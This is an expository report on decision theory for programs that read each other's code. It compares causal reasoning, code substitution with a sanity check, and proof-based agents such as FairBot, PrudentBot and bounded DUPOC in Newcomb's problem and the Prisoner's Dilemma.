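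A programmer could add CliqueBot's rule to X as an exception for exact copies. orthonormal considers this exception justified but ad hoc, since it gives no guidance about other games. Relaxing the exception is also risky. Suppose X cooperates whenever it can prove that the two programs make the same move, and its opponent is CooperateBot. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate and therefore make the same move. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. X cooperates and gets 2, when it could have gotten 3 by defecting.

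Newcomb's problem turns out the same way as the game against a copy. Two-boxing pays 1 more than one-boxing whatever the predictor P has done, and it is also X's only equilibrium strategy, so X takes both boxes whether or not it can deduce P's prediction. P can work this out from X's code, so it leaves the opaque box empty. If X deduces P's prediction, it chooses between 0 and 1 and takes both boxes. The dominance argument also covers a choice between 100 and 101, but an accurate predictor never gives that choice to a program that two-boxes.

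### What is already settled

Causal decision theorists defend these results by asking what an agent can still affect when it chooses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker suggested a way to build this into the calculation when he wrote to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. They weight each outcome by the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". The choice does not cause the prediction, so this conditional and "if I were to take both boxes, the prediction would have been one-boxing" are each as probable as a prediction of one-boxing. That prediction therefore has the same probability in both calculations, and two-boxing is worth more.

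In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis traces the dispute to a different kind of conditional. One-boxers are persuaded that they will end up with a million if they leave the second box alone, and without it if they don't. Lewis replies that the million is either there or not, and that nobody in this position can choose whether they get it. Similarly, when X runs, it can choose its own move but not whether it faces an opponent that cooperates or one that defects.

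Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, formalizes this requirement with a condition he takes from Gibbard. For each act A and state S, the agent must be certain that S would hold if it did A exactly when S actually holds. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, states a similar principle in terms of possible worlds. To judge an option, the agent should consider worlds where it takes that option and every fact that its decision does not causally affect is the same as in the actual world.

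Holding such facts fixed can protect an agent whose code someone else has read. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly from the program's code whether it would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse, but not otherwise. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

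An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying is a sign that there is no scandal, and the $100 million payment is less than the $150 million a scandal would cost. A causal decision theorist refuses, because the payment cannot affect whether there is a scandal. The researcher can therefore take $100 million from the evidential agent whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. Including losses from the scandal itself, the evidential agent loses $100.2 million on average and the causal agent loses $0.6 million.

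An exercise in Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a related reason for holding the facts fixed. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 95% of the time and threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays 10. An evidential decision theorist knows they would take both boxes after seeing the contents, and they value two-boxing at only 6. They value paying to stay ignorant and then taking one box at 95 − 10 = 85, so they pay. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes either way and has no reason to pay.

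### "Why aren't you rich?"

The best-known objection to two-boxing is that people who do it end up poor, which one-boxers take as evidence that causal decision theory is not rational. The usual reply is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Schwarz's textbook adds that people who fly business class are generally richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket does not make anyone rich. On this view, one-boxers who found the money were lucky to have better options. With this report's sums, they chose between 100 and 101, while two-boxers who found an empty box chose between 0 and 1. Each one-boxer therefore gave up 1, and each two-boxer took everything available.

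Some people think this reply fails if the predictor is certain to be right, since the choice then seems to be between the million and the thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia, following Howard Sobel, answers that even then a one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes, because the million was already there and certainty about the prediction doesn't mean the choice put it there.

In a 2021 post, Schwarz argues that comparing riches is relevant only when everybody faces the same choice. He imagines a host who offers a five-star menu to guests who have endorsed causal decision theory, and rotten rat meat or stale bread to guests who have endorsed evidential decision theory. The first group eats better, but this is no evidence for its theory because the groups had different options. Schwarz also points out that followers of causal decision theory consistently do better in some other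 repeated problems, so the argument from riches would count against the evidential theory too.

The dinner differs from Newcomb's problem in that the host sorts guests by the theory they have endorsed, whatever they would order, while P sorts programs by the output it predicts. If P correctly predicts that a program will one-box, the opaque box is full, however the program is written and whatever theory its programmer holds. This difference makes it harder to say that P is biased against a theory, but it does not defeat the causal reply, which depends only on the sorting being over before the program chooses.

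In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer called Erica and a two-boxer called Chloe argue about which comparison is fair. Erica counts long-run riches as evidence of rationality if people repeatedly face the same choice and choose the same way. Chloe objects that this compares people who had different opportunities. When Erica presses her on which comparison would be fair, Chloe eventually abandons the familiar versions of causal decision theory for a new one, on which the sign of rationality is the wealth people create rather than the wealth they have. Chloe's objection answers Erica's original challenge, but the dialogue suggests that the standard theory isn't enough to explain how rational choice and riches are connected.

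### Outcomes that cannot occur

Against a copy, the causal calculation still uses all four cells of the payoff table, even though two identical deterministic programs cannot make different moves. Nobody can receive the 3 for defecting while the copy cooperates or the 0 for cooperating while it defects. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal decision theory ignores a logical connection between the two actions because the connection is not causal. Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* raises the same objection for software twins, which can only both cooperate or both defect, and do better if both cooperate.

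One commenter on Soares's essay proposed removing impossible outcomes before applying any decision theory, as a chess program considers only legal moves. In the game against a copy, this would leave payoffs of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. But other readers pointed out that a deterministic program in a deterministic world has only one possible outcome. If X removed all the others, it would have nothing to compare, and every decision theory would give the same answer. If X removed only the outcomes it could prove impossible in the time available, the remaining options would depend on how it searched for proofs. One reader warned that removing too many outcomes could lead an agent to harm itself, as self-fulfilling proofs do.

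A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that the same objection applies to the case for cooperating. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are not both possible, because only one of them is consistent with the program that has already been copied. If X is a program that defects, "both cooperate" is as impossible as "X cooperates and its copy defects", so anyone who recommends cooperation because it leads to 2 is also relying on an outcome that cannot occur.

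This reply is correct, but limited. To compare actions, X has to assign values to actions it will not take. Joyce holds that agents in general should be able to do this, so that someone who is certain to do A can still say that B would have been better than C. Output substitution meets this requirement because U(a, Y(X)) has a value for every a, even when X can prove what it will output. Impossibility alone is therefore not enough to disqualify an outcome.

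But the reply does not show that causal decision theory uses the right impossible outcomes. When X considers cooperating with its copy, it supposes that its own code returns "cooperate" while the same code, run on the other side, returns "defect". Supporters of cooperation can accept that every alternative to the actual outcome is impossible and still object to supposing that one computation has two different results. A causal decision theorist will answer that the programs match because they share a past, which X's choice cannot change, just as the smoker in the earlier example cannot change her genes by giving up smoking. The comparison is not exact, because a gene only makes smoking more likely, whereas the same deterministic code with the same input must return the same output. To preserve that connection, X would have to suppose a change in something on Y's side as well as in its own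 output.

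## Replacing the agent's code with a constant program

The simplest change X can suppose on Y's side is that Y reads a different program in place of X's code. X can work out how Y would respond to a program that always cooperates and to one that always defects, then take the action whose program does better. In *Decision Theories*, orthonormal presents this as a first attempt at timeless decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent considering an action should also suppose that its opponent has predicted that action. Orthonormal calls the attempt Not Quite Timeless Decision Theory because it has faults.

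### The procedure

X receives the code of the game and the code of Y, and then takes these steps:

1. For each action a, X writes down the constant program A_a.
2. X deduces Y(A_a), the move Y makes when it reads A_a in place of X's code.
3. X looks up the payoff U(a, Y(A_a)).
4. X outputs the action with the highest payoff.

If X can't deduce one of Y's moves, it needs a fallback, such as the equilibrium strategy that the causal program uses. The constant program A_a appears only in the calculation. The game still runs X, and Y still reads X's real code.

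The deductions are often easy because X only needs to deduce Y's output on each constant program A_a. A_a has a single instruction, so Y can predict it without much work, and X never has to predict itself. The causal program, by contrast, has to deduce Y(X) while Y may be trying to deduce X(Y). If Y halts when it reads the constant programs, X can run Y on each of them.

Replacing the agent's code with a constant program removes the self-fulfilling prediction that could leave the causal program with 1 instead of 2 in the game of going left or right, where Y copies X's move. X finds that Y goes left against the program that always goes left, and right against the program that always goes right. X therefore goes right, since that yields 2 and going left yields 1. Y copies it, and both get 2, whatever order X uses to search for proofs.

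### Comparing the two formulas

Output substitution chooses the a that maximises

U(a, Y(X)),

and code substitution chooses the a that maximises

U(a, Y(A_a)).

The second formula differs from the first only in replacing Y(X) with Y(A_a). In the first formula, Y's move does not vary with a, so X compares payoffs within one column of the table. In the second, Y's move may depend on a, so X compares one cell from each row, and these cells may lie in different columns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting beats cooperating within each column, but mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection.

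Y can respond to the two constant programs in four ways:

| Y against CooperateBot | Y against DefectBot | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | X's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 3 | defect |
| cooperates | defects | 2 | 1 | cooperate |
| defects | cooperates | 0 | 3 | defect |
| defects | defects | 0 | 1 | defect |

So X cooperates only if Y would cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot. In every other case X defects, as the causal program does. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem X takes one box only if the predictor P would predict both constant programs correctly. If P predicted that both would take one box, X would compare payoffs of 100 and 101 and take both boxes.

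The two rules must agree if Y makes the same move against X as against every constant program A_a, which is always the case when Y ignores the code it reads. Otherwise, the rules may still recommend the same action but assign it different payoffs. For example, if Y cooperates with both constant programs but defects against X, both rules recommend defecting, but the payoff under code substitution is 3, while X actually gets 1.

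The value that code substitution assigns to its chosen action is correct if Y treats X as it treats the corresponding constant program. With a* for the chosen action, this condition is

Y(X) = Y(A_a*).

If Y responds to X as it would to the constant program X imitates, X gets exactly the payoff it calculated, which is also the most that any constant program gets against Y. In orthonormal's description, the procedure finds the most successful constant strategy and mimics its output. But it doesn't check that Y will respond to the mimic as it would to the original.

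### Five opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The second row of the table above needs an opponent that mirrors the move it predicts. Barasz and colleagues define one called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. The next table compares the two rules against FairBot and four other opponents. In the last row, each program meets an exact copy of itself.

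| Opponent Y | Y against CooperateBot / DefectBot | X uses code substitution | X uses output substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperates / cooperates | defects, gets 3 | defects, gets 3 |
| DefectBot | defects / defects | defects, gets 1 | defects, gets 1 |
| FairBot | cooperates / defects | cooperates, gets 2 | defects, gets 1 |
| CliqueBot | defects / defects | defects, gets 1 | defects, gets 1 |
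| Copy of X | defects / defects | defects, gets 1 | defects, gets 1 |

Substituting code helps only against FairBot. CliqueBot defects against X and both constant programs because none of them has the same text as CliqueBot.

The FairBot row assumes that each program can infer enough about the other. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because Peano Arithmetic easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. To conclude that FairBot defects against DefectBot, X has to show that Peano Arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. X can do this if its inference module assumes that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. X then compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with a payoff of 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

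FairBot now needs a proof that X cooperates. One exists because X halts, and Peano Arithmetic can prove the output of any halting program by tracing its steps. But a practical FairBot has to stop its search at some proof length N. If X learns how FairBot treats DefectBot by running FairBot through every proof up to that length, a trace of X's run will be longer than any proof FairBot examines. Unless a shorter proof exists, FairBot defects and X gets 0. If X instead uses the brief argument from consistency, the trace may be short enough for FairBot to find. Whether X gets 2 therefore depends on how it reaches its decision as well as on the decision itself.

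### Defecting against a copy

When X plays against a copy of itself, it first has to deduce how the copy would treat CooperateBot. The copy would run the same procedure with CooperateBot as its opponent:

1. CooperateBot cooperates with both constant programs.
2. Cooperating with CooperateBot is therefore worth 2, and defecting is worth 3.
3. The copy defects against CooperateBot.

The copy would also defect against DefectBot, since it would get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. X therefore values cooperating with its copy at 0 and defecting at 1. X defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

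The causal program reaches the same result for a different reason. It holds the copy's move fixed, whereas code substitution lets the copy's move change with the program it reads. The problem with code substitution is that CooperateBot is a poor stand-in for X. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so an opponent can safely exploit it. X would cooperate only with some opponents, so the copy's treatment of CooperateBot doesn't show how it would treat X.

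Opponents that are not copies can also cause this problem. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with a program only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the program cooperates with PrudentBot, and Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption of its own consistency proves that the program defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, and DefectBot fails the first because it does not cooperate with PrudentBot. PrudentBot defects against both, so X defects and gets 1. But X already defects against DefectBot, so a version of X that provably cooperated with PrudentBot, and was otherwise the same, would pass both tests and get 2.

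X could avoid defecting against its copy if it stopped exploiting CooperateBot. A commenter on *Decision Theories* proposed a program that works out what its opponent would do against CooperateBot and makes the same move. It cooperates with CooperateBot, so it also cooperates with its own copies. The commenter accepted the loss of 1 against CooperateBot so that the program would be simple and predictable.

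orthonormal replied that playing against a constant program amounts to a one-player game, and that a rational agent should win when nobody else is involved. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example about a person with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. On paper this makes the virus a CooperateBot, yet nobody would go out and infect their friends to repay it. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

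The commenter's program is also exploitable. An opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against every other program gets 3, while the commenter's program gets 0. The commenter's program thus loses a point against constant programs without gaining protection from programs that base their move on their opponent.

### Newcomb's problem and other predictors

In Newcomb's problem, a competent predictor P predicts both constant programs correctly, so the one that always one-boxes gets 100 and the one that always two-boxes gets 1. X compares these payoffs and takes one box. If P can also follow X's reasoning, it predicts that X will one-box and fills the box, so X gets 100. The causal program gets 1 from the same predictor.

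X's code is more complicated than either constant program, so P might be able to analyse the constant programs but not X. Suppose P leaves the opaque box empty unless it can prove that its opponent one-boxes. X's calculation still gives 100 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so X takes one box. But P couldn't prove that X one-boxes, so it left the box empty. X gets 0, the worst payoff in the game, when two-boxing would have given it 1.

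If P instead fills the box whenever it is unsure, X gets 100 and could have had 101 by two-boxing. In both cases P's treatment of X does not depend on what X outputs, so two-boxing is better by exactly 1, as the causal theorist says. One-boxing is the more profitable disposition only if P can analyse X, but the calculation gives 100 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing in all three cases.

A programmer who was unsure whether P can analyse X might still accept the risk. Let s be the probability that P can, and suppose that P leaves the box empty otherwise. A one-boxing program gets 100 × s on average and a two-boxing program gets 1 either way, so one-boxing is better if s is above 0.01. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the opponent mirrors X's move if it can predict it and defects otherwise. A cooperating program then gets 2 × s on average and a defecting program gets 1, so cooperating is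 better only if s is above 0.5. X's procedure doesn't use s, so it takes the same action whatever s is.

Code substitution can also help X against a predictor that wants to exploit it. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's sale, the seller puts money only in boxes she predicts the buyer won't take. Suppose she predicts constant programs as accurately as other buyers. Then a program that always buys the same box loses 25 cents on average, and one that buys nothing loses nothing. X therefore buys nothing, whereas a buyer who treats the contents as fixed keeps buying boxes.

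X can do even better if its options include choosing a box at random. orthonormal allows such additions, treating a randomised equilibrium as another action with its own row in the table. X would then choose at random and make a profit, as the causal program does when it can't deduce which box is full.

The same calculation applies to the trading program in Soares and Fallenstein's virus example, where the researcher releases the virus only if the program is almost certain to pay. A constant program that always pays faces the demand and loses the money, while one that always refuses never faces the demand. Code substitution therefore recommends refusing, and if the researcher can see that in X's code, X avoids the loss.

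### What the calculation establishes

orthonormal says that this procedure is "not counterfactual reasoning", since X considers only what Y would do against some other, simpler program. What Y would do there does not depend on X's output, so spurious counterfactuals do not arise, and a sound inference module gives X correct values for both constant programs.

But those values are the payoffs of CooperateBot and DefectBot. X can treat them as the payoffs it would get itself only by assuming that Y responds to X as it would to a constant program that makes the same move. The proofs do not establish this assumption, which holds for only some opponents.

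Barasz and colleagues describe one class of opponents for which this is true. They study modal agents, which are programs that choose a move based on what can be proved about their opponent's moves. The simplest kind, of rank 0, considers only the opponent's moves against the agent itself. FairBot is an example. If Peano Arithmetic proves that two programs make the same move against a rank-0 agent, the agent treats them alike.

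If a program halts, its move can be proved, so a rank-0 agent treats it exactly like the constant program that makes the same move. No halting program can therefore get more from the agent than the better of the two constant programs gets. Code substitution guarantees X that amount, provided X can deduce how the agent treats both constant programs. The guarantee depends on the unlimited proof search in the definition of modal agents, and as the case of FairBot showed, it can fail if the search stops too early.

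PrudentBot is not covered, because its move also depends on how X plays against DefectBot. Its move does not depend on how a program is written. Barasz and colleagues prove that every modal agent treats two programs alike if they provably make the same moves against all opponents. But X and CooperateBot make different moves against some opponents, even if both would cooperate in the present game. An opponent can therefore judge programs entirely by their behaviour and still treat X differently from the constant program whose output X copies.

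### Opponents that treat X differently

Two opponents, invented only for illustration, show how the assumption can fail. PickyBot cooperates only if its opponent's source code is exactly CooperateBot's, and LenientBot defects only if its opponent's source code is exactly DefectBot's. Both cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot, so X compares a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1 and cooperates, as it does with FairBot.

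PickyBot reads X's code, finds that it isn't the text of CooperateBot, and defects. X gets 0 but would have gotten 1 by defecting. LenientBot finds that X's code isn't the text of DefectBot and cooperates. X gets 2 but would have gotten 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues describe two opponents that cause the same errors without checking a program's literal text. TrollBot cooperates with a program only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot passes this test and DefectBot does not, so X cooperates with TrollBot. But X defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects and X gets 0. JustBot cooperates with a program only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. X cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates and X gets 2. X could have gotten 3 by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against JustBot.

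The last column of this table gives the payoff to a program that defects against the opponent in question but is otherwise the same as X.

| Opponent Y | Value X assigns to cooperating / defecting | Y against X | X gets | The defecting version gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 / 1 | cooperates | 2 | 1 |
| PickyBot | 2 / 1 | defects | 0 | 1 |
| LenientBot | 2 / 1 | cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| TrollBot | 2 / 1 | defects | 0 | 1 |
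| JustBot | 2 / 1 | cooperates | 2 | 3 |

X makes the same calculation in all five rows, and cooperating is the better choice only in the first.

Programs similar to TrollBot and JustBot have appeared in practice, though Barasz and colleagues don't expect such opponents to arise naturally. The organiser of a tournament on LessWrong gave a sample entry that cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with CooperateBot. It works much like TrollBot, with CooperateBot in place of DefectBot. X would cooperate with the sample entry, because CooperateBot passes its test and DefectBot fails it. But the entry would defect, because X defects against CooperateBot, and X would get 0.

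In episode 49 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs relied on simple features of the text of their opponents' code, such as whether it contained a particular word. He thought the results were close to nonsense, partly because so many entrants thought this way. The episode also describes a tournament with a time limit and very short programs, in which simple text analysis was better than nothing for entrants who couldn't manage anything cleverer.

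One forum member suggested a program called TabooBot, which defects if the letter D, the symbol for defecting, appears anywhere in its opponent's code. CooperateBot can be written without a D, but the simplest DefectBot contains one, so X cooperates. But X's own code probably contains a D too, because X has to consider both actions. TabooBot therefore defects, and X gets 0, as it does against PickyBot.

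Opponents like these raise a further difficulty, because a constant program can be written in many ways. An extra space or a comment changes the text of CooperateBot without changing what it does. If X uses a version that differs from PickyBot's by one space, PickyBot defects against that version. X then compares 0 with 1 and defects, which is the right choice, but only because of how the program happened to be written. If Y checks the literal text, its response to a program that always cooperates depends on which version it reads. Output substitution avoids this problem because Y reads only the real X's text.

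An opponent can also respond to X's own text. Barasz and colleagues note that for any program X, there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X, so no program can do best against every opponent. Code substitution would value defecting against this opponent at 3, because the opponent cooperates with both constant programs. X would therefore defect, but it would get 1 instead of the predicted 3. Defecting would still be the right choice, since cooperating would have given X 0.

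An opponent designed to look like FairBot is more damaging. Someone who has X's code knows that X will cooperate with any program that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. A program that meets both conditions but defects against X gets 3, whereas FairBot gets 2 against X. orthonormal concedes that other programs could exploit X this way. The causal program never gets less than 1 because it always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but code substitution loses that protection whenever it recommends cooperating.

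The calculation goes wrong in different ways against PickyBot and LenientBot. Against PickyBot, X expects 2 from the action it takes but gets 0. It could discover this error by deducing Y(X) before it moves. Against LenientBot, X correctly expects 2 from cooperating but undervalues defecting, the action it rejects. It values defecting at 1 because that is what DefectBot gets, but a version of X that defected would get 3. Deducing Y(X) does not reveal this error, because LenientBot cooperates with X, just as FairBot does. To tell LenientBot from FairBot, X would have to know how each treats a program that resembles X but defects, and neither output substitution nor code substitution with constant programs considers such a program.

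## Checking the answer and imitating richer programs

X got 0 against PickyBot because it worked out how PickyBot treats CooperateBot, but not how PickyBot would treat X. It got 2 instead of 3 against LenientBot because DefectBot was the only defecting program it considered. In the third part of *Decision Theories*, orthonormal makes two changes to the procedure that address these mistakes: X checks its answer before acting on it, and it also considers substitutes that respond to their opponent.

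### The sanity check

Let u\* be the payoff that code substitution predicts for its chosen action a\*. Before X outputs a\*, it tries to prove that

U(a\*, Y(X)) ≥ u\*.

orthonormal calls this a sanity check. X is checking that Y treats its real code at least as well as Y treated the substitute. If X finds a proof, it outputs a\*. Otherwise it falls back on an equilibrium strategy, which means defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

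Against PickyBot, X predicts a payoff of 2 from cooperating but would actually get 0. The check fails, so X defects and gets 1 instead of 0.

The check gives X the same protection against an opponent that imitates FairBot and then defects. Defecting always yields at least 1, so code substitution recommends cooperating only when it predicts a payoff of 2. X can't get 2 by cooperating unless Y cooperates too, so X never cooperates while Y defects. orthonormal calls the repaired program unexploitable in the same sense as the causal program.

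In Newcomb's problem, suppose again that P can analyse the constant programs but not X, and leaves the opaque box empty when its analysis is inconclusive. X can't prove that the box is full, so it takes both boxes and gets 1 instead of 0. If P can analyse X, the check creates a circular dependency, because X one-boxes only if it can prove that P fills the box, and P fills the box only if it can prove that X one-boxes. The original procedure avoided this because X never had to predict how Y would respond to X.

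Output substitution also uses Y(X), but it chooses the best reply to that move, which in these games is always the dominant action. The check only compares the payoff from a\* with its target and ignores the other action's payoff. The check therefore doesn't help against LenientBot, which cooperates with X, so X gets the payoff of 2 it predicted. It doesn't help against a copy either, because the copy still defects against both constant programs, so X still defects and gets 1.

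### Substitutes that respond

orthonormal's second change is to add substitutes that try to deduce what Y does and then respond to it. Let f be a function that assigns one of X's actions to each of Y's actions. The program A_f tries to deduce Y(A_f), the move Y makes when it reads A_f, and outputs f of that move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are four such functions:

| Substitute | If Y cooperates | If Y defects |
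|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates |
| DefectBot | defects | defects |
| Mirroring program | cooperates | defects |
| Reversing program | defects | cooperates |

The last two programs defect if they can't deduce Y's move. X works out what each substitute would get against Y, picks the most successful one, runs the sanity check, and takes the action that substitute would take.

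The reversing program improves X's result against LenientBot:

1. LenientBot defects only against the exact text of DefectBot, so it cooperates with the reversing program.
2. The reversing program deduces this, defects and gets 3.
3. CooperateBot and the mirroring program would get 2, and DefectBot would get 1, so X picks the reversing program.
4. LenientBot also cooperates with X, so defecting pays X the predicted 3. The check succeeds, and X defects.

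X's payoff rises from 2 to 3. But the reversing program succeeds here only because it defects and its text differs from DefectBot's, so a copy of DefectBot with one extra space would have done just as well.

The wider family doesn't help against JustBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with FairBot. If the reversing program provably cooperated with FairBot, FairBot would cooperate in return. But the reversing program cooperates only when it has deduced that its opponent will defect, so it doesn't provably cooperate with FairBot. JustBot therefore defects against it, and the best substitute still gets 2.

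The next table gives X's payoff under the original procedure and after each change, assuming that the programs find all the proofs they need.

| Opponent Y | Constant programs, no check | Constant programs with check | All four programs with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PickyBot | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| TrollBot | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LenientBot | 2 | 2 | 3 |
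| JustBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy of X | 1 | 1 | 2 |

PrudentBot defects against both constant programs. It cooperates with the mirroring program because that program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. X also does both and gets a payoff of 2.

If X has n actions and Y has m, there are n^m functions to consider, which is 27 when each player has three actions and ten billion when each has ten. orthonormal thinks of each function as a deal, in which X offers to do one thing if it deduces that Y will do another. X looks for the deal it likes best among those Y would accept from a substitute, then checks that Y also accepts it from X.

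### Why two such programs cooperate

Suppose that X and Y both follow the full procedure in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If X considers replacing itself with CooperateBot, the substitute gets 0 because Y exploits it. DefectBot gets 1. The mirroring program gets 2, because Y treats that program much as Y would treat an accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem. No substitute can get 3, because Y's check stops Y from cooperating with a defector. X therefore picks the mirroring program and plans to cooperate, and Y does the same.

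Both programs still have to pass their checks. Let S be the statement "Y cooperates with X" and T the statement "X cooperates with Y". X needs a proof of S, and Y needs a proof of T. orthonormal argues as follows:

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Then X's check succeeds, so X cooperates and T is true.
3. Cooperation therefore passes Y's check, so Y cooperates and S is true.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
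5. X's check therefore succeeds, and both programs cooperate.

One reader found a gap in line 3, where Y needs a proof of T but line 2 shows only that T is true. In reply, orthonormal said that the argument works. The gap can be closed because a proof is a finite text that can be checked mechanically, so if S has a proof, the system can also prove that it has one. The system can then prove that X finds the proof and cooperates, which gives Y its proof of T.

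Line 2 has a problem of its own. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that X's check may fail even if a proof of S exists. No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, so a program that gives up and plays its fallback may do so too early. Nesov listed three remedies:

- An oracle could report whether a proof exists, but the players would then no longer be algorithms.
- A programmer could prove a limit on the length of the shortest proof of S and make X search at least that far.
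- X could search forever, but it would then be unable to act in many situations.

orthonormal put a warning at the top of the post that its main result, as written, is flawed. The flaw had at first seemed fatal, but orthonormal later found a fix.

Even with a sound proof, the check can make X reject offers that would leave it better off than mutual defection. Readers discussed an opponent that offers to cooperate with 99% probability if X cooperates with certainty. With the payoffs used here, X would average 1.98 and the opponent 2.01. If the opponent would have cooperated fully with one of the substitutes, X predicts a payoff of 2, so the offer fails the check by 0.02 and X defects. If the opponent defects too, each gets 1. orthonormal acknowledged the trade-off, since a program that accepts such offers gives clever opponents a reason to make them. Two programs will also fail to agree if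 each accepts only its own preferred deal and those deals differ.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

FairBot is in effect the mirroring program without a list of substitutes. Barasz and colleagues prove that two FairBots cooperate, a result Vladimir Slepnev found first. Their proof uses two versions of FairBot whose source code may differ. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first", and write □ for "it is provable that".

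1. □A → B and □B → A, by the definition of FairBot.
2. Therefore (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, A and B are both true.

Applying the theorem to both statements at once avoids the gap in orthonormal's line 3. The two FairBots are much less fragile than two CliqueBots because they can be written in different programming languages and can even use different proof systems, provided the systems have enough in common.

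FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could get 3 by defecting. A program that looks only at how its opponent treats it can't avoid this. Barasz and colleagues show that any rank-0 modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. Once FairBot provably cooperates with the agent, the agent can't distinguish it from CooperateBot. To do so, the agent has to check how they treat a third program.

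This is the purpose of PrudentBot's requirement that its opponent provably defect against DefectBot. The requirement lets PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot and get a payoff of 3, while still cooperating with FairBot and other PrudentBots.

The DefectBot test relies on the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, PrudentBot could not prove that its copies defect against DefectBot, so it would defect against its copies.

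Code substitution and PrudentBot both work out Y(DefectBot), but they use the answer differently. Code substitution uses it to predict how Y would respond if X defected, and so to calculate the value of defecting. PrudentBot uses it to check whether Y refuses to cooperate with at least one defector, and never assumes that Y would treat PrudentBot like DefectBot. To find out how Y will treat it, PrudentBot looks for a separate proof about its own real code.

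The test can still mislead PrudentBot, because a program that defects against DefectBot may not defect against other programs that defect. LenientBot defects against DefectBot and provably cooperates with PrudentBot, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2. It could have got 3, as X does with all four substitutes.

Such programs are also limited in how much they can predict. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of slower and slower FairBots, each reasoning in a stronger system than the last. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with any FairBot in the series that is slow enough.

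### Proofs of limited length

These results allow proofs of any length, which no real program could search through. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that makes Nesov's second remedy workable in some cases. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies it to a bounded FairBot called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC(k) searches all proofs of up to k characters.

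The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k and an increasing function f(k) that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of k. Suppose the system can prove that, for every k above some threshold, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above another threshold. For DUPOC, p(k) is the statement that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy, and f(k) is k. The copies therefore cooperate when k is large enough.

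When Critch and colleagues put the problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and both programs would defect. The usual reasoning is that each program has to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on without end. Löb's theorem avoids this regress by using a statement that refers to its own proof.

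CUPOD, the reverse of DUPOC, cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. For large k it defects against its copy, even though it looks more generous than DUPOC. Oesterheld explains why to Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. If two programs each output A when they can prove that the other outputs A, both will output A, whether A is cooperation or defection. To get cooperation this way, the programmer therefore has to choose it as the action to prove.

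Critch and colleagues also study CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Like the conditional that misled the naive program, this one is true whenever its "if" part is false, which here means whenever CIMCIC defects. But CIMCIC cooperates as soon as it proves the conditional, which makes the "if" part true, so the opponent must cooperate too. For large k, CIMCIC cooperates both with its copies and with DUPOC. It avoids spurious counterfactuals because it uses only one conditional, about the action it then takes, whereas the naive program also relied on a conditional about the action it rejected.

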